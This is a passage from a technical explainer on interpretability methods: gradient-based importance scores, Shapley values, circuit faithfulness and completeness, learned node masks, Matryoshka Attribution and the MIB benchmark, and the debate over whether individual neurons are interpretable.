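This is Mozer and Smolensky's estimate except for the absolute value, which makes the slope useful at the end of training. If h × ∂C/∂h is 2 on one image and −2 on the next, its average is zero, but the average of its absolute value is 2.

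To test the criterion, Molchanov and colleagues removed each of the 4,224 filters in VGG-16, an image classifier that they had adapted to recognise bird species. They then compared the ranking by actual change in loss with the rankings from cheaper scores:

| Score | Rank correlation within layers | Across layers, raw scores | Across layers, normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weights | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
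| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Taylor criterion | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The raw Taylor scores performed poorly across layers because their scale changes with depth. Dividing each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer solved the problem in this case. For AlexNet on ImageNet, however, the normalised scores had a correlation across layers of 0.55, lower than the 0.67 for the raw size of the weights and the 0.72 for Optimal Brain Damage.

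The researchers also used the criterion to shrink networks, retraining them as they removed filters. This cut the computation in a gesture recogniser by a factor of 12.6 and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. Because of the retraining, successful pruning is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. When they pruned AlexNet on ImageNet, removing filters at random was at most 4 per cent worse than using the criterion, for the same amount of computation.

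### Saturation and integrated gradients

The Taylor criterion assumes that the slope at the current activation continues all the way to zero. Suppose a network's output is

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − h),

and h is 2. The ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so f is 1. A slightly higher or lower h would leave f at 1, so the gradient is 0 and the estimated effect of removal is 2 × 0 = 0. But setting h to 0 makes the ReLU return 1, which lowers f from 1 to 0. The node is saturated, meaning that its activation is already past the point where small changes matter.

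The estimate can also be too large. If the output is ReLU(h − 1) and h is 1.1, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 1.1, but removing the node lowers the output by only 0.1.

Integrated gradients avoids both errors by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline to the actual activation. Arora and colleagues write the score of node v, for an input x and a baseline input x′, as

Δv × (1/n) Σ_i ∂m/∂v at v⁽ⁱ⁾.

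Here Δv is v(x) − v(x′), m is the performance measure, and the n values v⁽ⁱ⁾ are evenly spaced between the two activations. For the saturated node, take the path from 0 to 2, cut it into four equal parts and measure the gradient in the middle of each:

| h | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in activation gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly how much the output falls when h drops to 0.

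With enough steps, moving one node's activation to the baseline while leaving the other nodes alone always gives the exact effect of replacing it. But each node needs its own set of runs, which takes at least as much compute as ablation. A few backward passes can score thousands of nodes only if those nodes move together, and each score then also depends on how the other nodes change.

### Conductance

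Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, move the whole input in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. Every hidden activation changes along the way. A node's conductance is the part of the output's change that flows through that node:

Cond_h(x) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)(∂h/∂x_i) dα.

The first factor in the product measures how the output F responds to the node, and the second measures how the node responds to input i. The formula evaluates both derivatives at a fraction α of the way along the line, and the integral adds up the results. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that this total equals integrated gradients computed along the path the node's activation takes.

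Conductance satisfies completeness, meaning the scores of all the nodes in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). Suppose the output is the product of two nodes whose activations rise steadily from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 3. The first node's conductance is ∫₀¹ 3α × 2 dα = 3. The second's is also 3, so together they account for the full output of 6. But removing either node would lower the output by 6, so a node's conductance can differ from its importance as measured by ablation.

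Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network for ImageNet photographs. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and compared each filter's conductance with the drop in the predicted label's score when they ablated that filter. They repeated the test with other importance measures and on a smaller network that classifies the sentiment of reviews. One of those measures, internal influence, averages the output's gradient along the path without multiplying by the change in activation.

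| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Activation does badly partly because a ReLU's output is never negative, even when the node lowers the final score. The simplest gradient score, activation × gradient, did best. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact because ablating filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient. Their defence is fair if the aim is to divide the whole prediction among the nodes, but in both networks activation × gradient better predicted the effect of removing one node.

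The evidence for conductance was clearer when the researchers removed several filters. Ablating an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484 in the image network, changed the network's prediction. Only three of the 100 images required ablating more than ten filters. Ablating the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for five images.

They also tested whether filters that matter for a class can identify it. For four sets of five classes, they selected the filters with the highest average scores and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. These are its accuracies over all four sets:

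| Score used to select filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
| Activation × gradient | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

Conductance selected the most informative filters, especially when the classifier could use only five. But this classifier is a kind of probe, so the test doesn't measure importance.

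### Attribution patching and RelP

Language-model researchers often want to know which nodes account for the difference between two similar inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Activation patching, another name for counterfactual ablation, gives one node its activation from the second input while the model runs on the first. Attribution patching estimates the result:

effect of patching v ≈ (v(x_patch) − v(x_original)) × ∂m/∂v,

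with the gradient taken on the original input. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and m is the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". If the gradient is 0.5, patching the neuron should change m by (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass are enough to score every node. Where no matching input exists, researchers can use a baseline of zero, which brings back activation × gradient.

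This estimate can fail completely in a deep model. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared it with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP blocks, its correlation with patching was 0.006. Their own method, relevance patching (RelP), reached 0.956.

RelP uses the same formula and the same number of passes but changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes credit backwards through a network while trying to keep the total constant. Three of its rules treat parts of the calculation as constants: the divisor in a normalisation step, the multiplier inside a function such as Swish, and the attention weights. Another rule halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two activations. These rules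 don't change the model's output.

This table shows what these changes achieve in small examples. In the first row, the output is the first entry of the vector (10, 1) divided by the vector's length.

| Activation to be scored | Activation × gradient | RelP | Output lost when it becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 in (10, 1), before normalisation | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| z = −2 in Swish(z) | 0.18 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
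| The 2 in 2 × 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| h = 2 in 1 − ReLU(1 − h) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first case, raising the 10 also raises the divisor, so the ordinary gradient is close to zero. Freezing the divisor recovers the true effect. For Swish, the ordinary estimate has the wrong sign. In the multiplication, the ordinary scores of the two factors would add up to 12, twice the output. Halving them gives each factor a score of 3, so they add up to the output of 6. RelP doesn't help with the saturated node, because freezing a ReLU that is off leaves its slope at zero.

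RelP also needs less computation than integrated gradients. In Arora and colleagues' experiments on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP took one backward pass and integrated gradients took ten, yet RelP was better in almost every setting at finding small sets of nodes that preserve the behaviour. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the two methods about equally good for sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. However, researchers have to choose suitable rules for each architecture, and RelP improved the estimates less for attention outputs than for MLP outputs.

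### Questions that attribution scores cannot answer

A complete score can still be useless for some questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

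Take two models with a single input x, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1:

f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = 3x − 2x².

Both outputs rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the actual value, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in both models. If x then rises to 1.1, f₁ rises to 1.1 but f₂ falls to 0.88. The score therefore doesn't show whether increasing x would raise or lower the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the current input, such as "rising" and "falling". For a model class as flexible as ordinary neural networks,

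sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where the two terms are the worst-case rates of correct answers for models of each kind. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the score can guarantee better results than guessing. A score of zero doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the feature, either. The ordinary gradient does answer these questions if the change is small enough.

The theorem covers the worst case, so the researchers also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed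 close to random guessing on the images.

These results concern input features, but the same reasoning applies to a hidden layer if we treat its activations as the inputs to the rest of the network. The results don't rule out using attribution to estimate the effect of ablation. In the example above, setting x to 0 lowers both outputs by 1, as the score indicates, but the score doesn't show how either output responds to a small increase in x.

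Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. This is reliable but can take a lot of computation. In their example, it takes about 20,000 runs to detect a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90 per cent of the time. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) take a related approach, training a ranking of components directly on the behaviour they want to preserve. They argue that the theorem doesn't apply to such a ranking.

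Correlated features are also hard to rank by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can at once be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete (ordering every pair). If one model relies on the first of two correlated features and an equally good model relies on the second, any fixed order is wrong for one of them. A ranking from one trained network may therefore not hold for another.

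Gradient scores are best for drawing up a shortlist. Researchers can score every neuron in a model, then ablate the top 100 individually, using the same dataset, performance measure and replacement value as for the scores. They should also ablate a random sample of low-scoring neurons, since a saturated neuron can matter and still score zero. They should ablate the top neurons together as well, because the separate effects may not add up to the joint effect. For example, if a network multiplies two nodes with values 2 and 3, setting either one or both to zero lowers the output by 6.

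## Dividing credit among nodes that work together

Suppose a network sorts reviews into positive and negative, and three of its nodes matter. Nodes A and B duplicate each other, and node C adds something separate. The network's accuracy depends on which of the three researchers leave intact:

| Nodes left intact | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| C alone | 60% |
| A, B or both | 80% |
| C and at least one of A and B | 90% |

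Removing one node at a time from the intact network gives A and B an importance of 0 and C an importance of 10 points. These scores miss the joint effect of A and B, because removing both lowers performance by 30 points. The scores also add up to only 10 points, although the three nodes together contribute 40.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of sharing credit in 1953, for games in which players cooperate. Applied to a network, it starts with no nodes intact, restores them one at a time and credits each node with the accuracy it adds when it arrives. A node's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orderings. Three nodes have six:

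| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| **Average** | **15** | **15** | **10** |

A adds 30 points if it arrives before B and nothing if it arrives later, so it averages 15. The same average can be written as a sum over sets of nodes:

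φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of nodes, S runs over every set that excludes node i, and v(S) is the performance with only the nodes in S intact. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the nodes in S arrive before i. For A, the four possible sets are none, B, C, and both B and C, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The sum is 30/3 + 0/6 + 30/6 + 0/3 = 15.

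The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that has four properties. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) lists them as efficiency, symmetry, linearity and the dummy axiom. Efficiency means that the values add up to the whole gain, here 15 + 15 + 10 = 90 − 50. Symmetry means that nodes that are interchangeable in every combination get equal values, as A and B do. The dummy axiom gives zero to a node that never changes performance. Linearity means that if the performance measure is a sum of two others, a node's value is the sum of its values on each. Hospitals that can't share patient data could therefore each score a network's nodes on their own data and add up the results.

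Even with these properties, a node's Shapley value may not match the effect of removing it. If A and B were not duplicates and each independently added 15 points, the three values would still be 15, 15 and 10, but removing A would lose 15 points instead of none. The value can also be smaller than the effect of removal. In the network that multiplies 2 by 3, each node has a Shapley value of 3, but removing either one would reduce the output by 6.

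### Neuron Shapley

The exact calculation requires measuring the network's performance with every subset of nodes: 8 subsets for three nodes and over a million for twenty. It is practical when there are few parts to compare. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it to divide an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values. Researchers have to estimate the division of credit for a whole network.

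Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, did this for Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters. They remove a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of validation images, and they don't retrain the network. They then use three shortcuts:

1. They sample random orderings instead of going through all of them. For each one, they start with the full network, remove filters one by one and record each drop in accuracy.
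2. They stop early. Once accuracy falls below a threshold (the paper gives both 10 and 20 per cent), they treat the network as dead and score all the remaining filters as zero for that ordering.
3. They concentrate on the filters whose place among the top 100 is still uncertain, using a method for what statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. Each filter has a confidence interval for its value. Suppose the 100th-largest estimate is 0.4 points. A filter with an interval from 0.6 to 0.9 is safely in and one with an interval from 0 to 0.1 is safely out, so only filters with intervals that straddle 0.4 need more samples.

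On a smaller network, the bandit algorithm used 8.7 per cent as many samples as plain random sampling and produced almost the same ranking (rank correlation 0.988). Scoring Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

Inception-v3's accuracy depended heavily on a few filters. Removing the ten with the highest values lowered it from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters did not change it. Removing the top 30 reduced accuracy to chance level. When filters were chosen by conductance, which took a similar amount of computation, about twice as many had to be removed to get the same result.

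Which filters matter most depends on how performance is measured. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters of a network that classifies faces by gender, using its accuracy on a set of photographs balanced by gender and skin colour. Some filters had negative values, meaning that on average they lowered this accuracy. Removing the worst of them raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7 to 81.9 per cent, and average accuracy from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent. In Inception-v3, the filters that helped an attacker fool the network with slightly altered images were mostly different from those that mattered for ordinary accuracy, and the two sets of values had a rank correlation of only 0.3. Removing 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100 to 0.1 per cent, though an attacker who knew about the change could design a new attack.

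*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) applies a related method to models as large as Mixtral-8×7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters. The method estimates each unit's contribution to every part of the output, such as each pixel of a generated image, instead of giving each unit a single number.

### Averaging over broken networks

Removing about 10 per cent of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to destroy its performance. More than 90 per cent of the positions in a removal order therefore add nothing to a filter's score, with or without early stopping. The differences between filters' scores come from networks that are damaged but still working.

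This greatly weakens the protection that the Shapley value gives to duplicates. Suppose for simplicity that a network works normally until a tenth of its filters are gone and then fails completely. A filter with no duplicate earns credit if it is among the first tenth removed, which happens in 10 per cent of orderings. A filter with a duplicate earns credit only if both are in the first tenth and the duplicate is removed first, which happens in about 0.5 per cent. Each filter in the pair therefore gets a twentieth of the credit it would get without a duplicate, whereas A and B in the three-node example each kept half.

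A high score is still informative, and Ghorbani and Zou confirmed that their top filters mattered by removing them directly. But a low score is weak evidence that a filter does nothing. The size of a score is also hard to interpret, because the average includes networks in which no filter could have helped. A filter worth 2 points in any working network would score about 0.2.

### Finding a set of nodes that is enough

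Researchers can look for a small set of nodes that reproduces a behaviour by itself, instead of scoring nodes separately. Such a set, together with the connections between its members, is called a circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for the name-completion task on which Li and Janson later compared ablation methods. Some heads detect which of the two names has appeared twice, some steer attention away from that name, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

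Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure how well a set C reproduces the behaviour of the full model M with

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where m(C) is performance with everything outside C ablated and m(∅) is performance with everything ablated. The ideal is 1. To find out whether C leaves anything out, they calculate the same ratio for the rest of the model, a measure that Arora and colleagues call completeness in their work on verb agreement:

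completeness(C) = [m(M without C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

Here the ideal is 0, because removing a complete set should leave none of the behaviour. In the three-node example, these are some of the possible sets:

| Set | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.75 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0 |

A and C together reproduce the network's full accuracy, so a search that rewards only faithfulness and small size will leave out B. But B still provides 30 of the 40 points when A and C are removed.

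Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with real attention heads. When they removed all the heads that copy the name, performance fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over, an example of the compensation that ablation often triggers. They therefore set a stricter test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after the removal of any subset K of the circuit:

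|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K.

F is the average score of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. The model's F was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87 per cent of the model's. When the same set of nodes, K, was removed from both, random choices of K produced only small gaps in F, but a search for the worst K found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole score. Faithfulness alone would have favoured a simpler circuit without the backup heads, which came within 0.1 of the model's F but was a worse explanation because it was easier to show that it was incomplete.

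Small circuits in other models also tend to become faithful before they become complete. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports on 16 circuits of 20 neurons each in a model that writes simple stories. Fourteen had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. A circuit that people can follow may also account for little of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues traced how a small language model makes a verb agree with a distant subject, using an 86-node circuit that was small enough to annotate by hand. Its faithfulness was 0.21.

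Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose a way to find the missing duplicates. They compare the effect of removing a connection from a working model with the effect of restoring it in a model whose other activations come from an altered input. In the three-node example, removing A loses no points, but restoring A alone gains 30. This pattern indicates an OR gate, in which either A or B is enough. Removing C loses 10 points and restoring it gains 10, so its contribution simply adds to the others. If two nodes formed an AND gate, in which both are necessary, removing either would lower performance, but restoring either alone would not raise it. Removal and restoration are the two extremes of the cases that the Shapley value averages, so reporting them separately preserves information that the average loses. The comparison works only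 if the removal and restoration searches use equally strict thresholds. Otherwise, some connections that simply add to the output will look like part of an AND or OR gate.

All these measurements depend on how researchers perform the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) identifies six choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value and whether to remove nodes or connections. Earlier studies made these choices differently, so their faithfulness scores are not directly comparable. The replacement value can also affect how complete a circuit is. If researchers patch in activations from a matching prompt, they will miss any node that is essential to the task but has the same activation for both prompts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation produced much more complete circuits for this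 reason.

### Learning which nodes to keep

With thousands of nodes, researchers can't test every possible set, but they can use gradient descent to search for a good one. They give each node a mask α_i between 0 and 1 and replace its activation h_i with

α_i h_i + (1 − α_i) r_i,

where r_i is the replacement value. A mask of 1 leaves the node alone and a mask of 0 ablates it. The model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks to minimise

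task loss + λ Σ_i α_i.

The second term is a penalty, λ, for each node kept. In the three-node example, if the penalty is 5 points of accuracy per node, keeping A and C scores 90 − 10 = 80, which is better than keeping all three (75) or A alone (75). At 15 points per node, A alone is best at 65. Keeping both A and B is not the best choice at any positive λ. Because the size of the set depends on λ, researchers who want sets of several sizes have to train several masks.

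Training can also settle on masks such as 0.5, which leave it unclear whether a node is included. One remedy is to compute each mask as σ(s_i/τ), where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), s_i is a learned score and τ is a temperature that falls during training. With a score of 1, the mask is 0.505 at a temperature of 50 and 0.99995 at 0.1. Another method, the hard concrete distribution, adds noise to the masks, stretches them slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips them to that range, so that many end up at exactly 0 or 1. These methods can be unstable and need careful tuning.

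### Matryoshka Attribution

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, which appeared in September 2026, Arora and colleagues train for all sizes at once. Like the nested sparse autoencoders of the same name, the method produces sets that fit inside one another. Every node has a score s_i, initially zero. At each training step, the method draws a random budget k between 1 and n − 1, and sets the masks to

α_i = σ(s_i + c_k),

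choosing the constant c_k so that the masks add up to k. It then runs the model with these masks, filling in the rest of each activation from a counterfactual input, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent to preserve the original answer. The budget replaces the charge λ.

For three nodes with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks would be:

| Budget | c_k | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
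| 1 | −1.11 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Every node's mask value rises with the budget, and the nodes keep the same order. After training, researchers can cut this ordering at any point to get a set of the size they want. Earlier mask methods needed a separate training run for each size, which took about 50 times as much training in the researchers' comparison and still gave worse results.

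The scores rank nodes but don't divide up credit. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change any mask, so their total has no meaning. Duplicates are still a problem. In the three-node example, the orderings that do best at every size are A, C, B and B, C, A, with accuracies of 80, 90 and 90 per cent for one, two and three nodes. Each ordering puts one of the identical nodes, A and B, first and the other last, even though their Shapley values are equal.

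A single ordering of nodes also can't always give the best set of every size. If two nodes are useful only together and a third is useful alone, the best single node is the third, but the best pair can be the other two. This may be uncommon in practice, since the older mask methods found nearly nested sets without being required to.

The method is closely related mathematically to gradient attribution. With plain gradient descent, the first training step gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients that weights the path unevenly and subtracts the mean score. Later steps can improve on that estimate because they measure each node's effect while other nodes are partly ablated.

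### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Arora and colleagues tested their method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* introduced in 2025 to compare methods under the same conditions. Its circuit track has four tasks: completing sentences with the right name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about object colours, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, mostly paired with tasks they do well. Methods rank either whole attention heads and MLP blocks or the connections between them. The benchmark then replaces everything outside the chosen set with activations from a counterfactual input.

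The benchmark also includes a model that researchers trained to contain a known circuit. Measuring the exact effect of patching one connection at a time identified the true connections with an AUC of 0.28, which is worse than guessing, while a version of integrated gradients reached 0.81. *MIB* suggests that the exact method did poorly because it is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples, and because the effects of changing connections separately may not predict what happens when many change together.

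The main metric, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from 0.1 per cent of the model to all of it. A second metric, the circuit–model distance (CMD), is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, so lower is better. On the benchmark's secret test set, Matryoshka Attribution averaged a CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

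Circuits that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of only 1. Faithfulness can exceed 1 here because performance is the right answer's score minus the wrong one's, which has no upper limit. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the correct name, and a circuit that leaves them out favours that name more strongly than the model does. The two metrics therefore reward different circuits. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), one combination of four methods had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on this task. Those figures can't come from the same circuits, since a CPR of 2.43 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 1.43. By the same arithmetic, the circuits behind the CPR of 5.6 have a CMD of at least 4.6, because they favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does.

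Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR. A circuit series with a faithfulness of 0 over half the range of sizes and 2 over the other half would score 1, the same as a perfect match throughout. They also object that CPR gives very little weight to small circuits, which are the most useful for explanation. Sizes between 50 and 100 per cent of the model make up half of the range, and a random ordering gains about 0.25 there because faithfulness has to reach 1 once the circuit contains the whole model. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which presents a competing method, attributes most of Matryoshka Attribution's lead in CPR to faithfulness above 1. That is plausible, because Matryoshka Attribution's training on this benchmark maximised the same difference in scores that CPR rewards.

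Arora and colleagues propose a fairer metric, Compactness. It measures how often the right answer still scores higher than the wrong one, which can't exceed 100 per cent, and averages this over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1 to 1 per cent of the model therefore counts as much as the range from 10 to 100 per cent. On Compactness, Matryoshka Attribution was better than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly worse for others. It scored higher than integrated gradients when the researchers drew small budgets more often during training, but this made its CPR somewhat worse.

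## Choosing between neurons and learned features

The model itself computes a neuron's activation, so researchers can record it without training anything. An SAE feature may be easier to name, but it belongs to a second network that only approximates the first, so the model may not use anything equivalent to it. Until recently, most researchers accepted that risk because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. According to several studies published in 2026, neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had thought.

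### The early case against neurons

The best-known figures come from "Towards Monosemanticity," a 2023 paper in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. An annotator rated neurons and SAE features from a one-layer transformer out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about what it represented, while the median SAE feature scored 12. The researchers had given the SAE more features than the layer had neurons because they believed the layer was using superposition.

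Neurons did little better in OpenAI's project of the same year, in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Cammarata, who started the project, writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. He now thinks that better tools and newer models give very different results. The 2023 studies covered a narrow range of models. One examined a single-layer model and the other a model from 2019, and neither model had the gated neurons that many current models use.

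### Verb agreement with 200 neurons

Some earlier comparisons also represented neurons by the wrong numbers. They used the outputs of an MLP block, each of which is a sum over all the block's neurons, instead of the neurons' activations. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 2 and multiplies the vector (0.6, −0.8, 0) by it, the neuron adds (1.2, −1.6, 0) to the outputs. Preserving that contribution takes one activation but two outputs. In Llama 3.1 8B the vector has 4,096 entries, so one neuron can affect all 4,096 outputs.

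Arora and colleagues measured the difference on verb agreement in that model. For each of four sentence patterns, they selected nodes using 300 pairs of sentence openings and tested them on 40 more pairs. Some patterns put a misleading noun next to the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs.

With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP, which estimates importance from a modified gradient, eliminated this difference. About 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at different tokens separately) then gave near-perfect faithfulness, and removing them destroyed almost all of the behaviour.

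If anything, the comparison favored SAEs, because their circuits could include the unexplained reconstruction error as a node. The neurons also kept their advantage over MLP outputs when the researchers selected nodes without a matching sentence for comparison. Ordinary text usually has no such matching sentence.

A small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret, so Arora and colleagues also examined what the neurons represent. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used cross-layer transcoders to trace such a question in a different model, and found separate steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose attribution score was at least 0.5 per cent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with particularly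 meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same kinds of groups as the transcoder features: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then multiplied the activations in one group at a time by a constant α:

v → α × v(x).

An α of 0 switches a neuron off, and an α of −1 reverses its contribution. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name a state capital other than Austin. Steering the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

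This evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, partly because their descriptions fitted, and they show results for one value of α between −4 and 4 for each group. Some descriptions fit only loosely. A neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". A more convincing test changed the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions in the dataset. On most of them, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

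### Readable neurons in larger models

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes much further than Arora and colleagues. He counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can take either sign has two. He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

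Cammarata also disagrees with the superposition hypothesis about why neurons respond to several things. Under that hypothesis, the grouping is arbitrary, so you can learn little about why a neuron has its particular meanings by studying it. Cammarata proposes that a neuron starts with one meaning and spreads to neighbouring ones during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

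The two accounts predict different things about small networks. If superposition is right, a network with fewer neurons should mix more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. InceptionV1 is the image classifier in which he and others had found the neuron for cats and cars. The smaller networks used one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds. Changing the architecture, but not the size or training data, made 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

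Cammarata also withdraws some of his own evidence. *Zoom In* described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. He now says no later neuron reads that combination.

The retraining experiment is stronger evidence than the audit because it changes the architecture while holding size and data fixed. It shows that messy neurons in one famous network resulted from the architecture rather than a shortage of space. Its implications for language models are less clear, because they have far more to represent than a photo classifier. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis.

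### Predicting and replacing a neuron's activations

In a companion study, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks. They found that ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those blocks raised loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also found that neurons had most of their influence in their most extreme positive and negative activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent.

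For these strong activations, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive them and which later parts of the model use them. They group similar cases into modes, and only then look at what the texts have in common. Two passages on different subjects can therefore belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

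AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the descriptions were then tested in several ways. In one test, a language model used the description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text contains few passages that almost fit the description.

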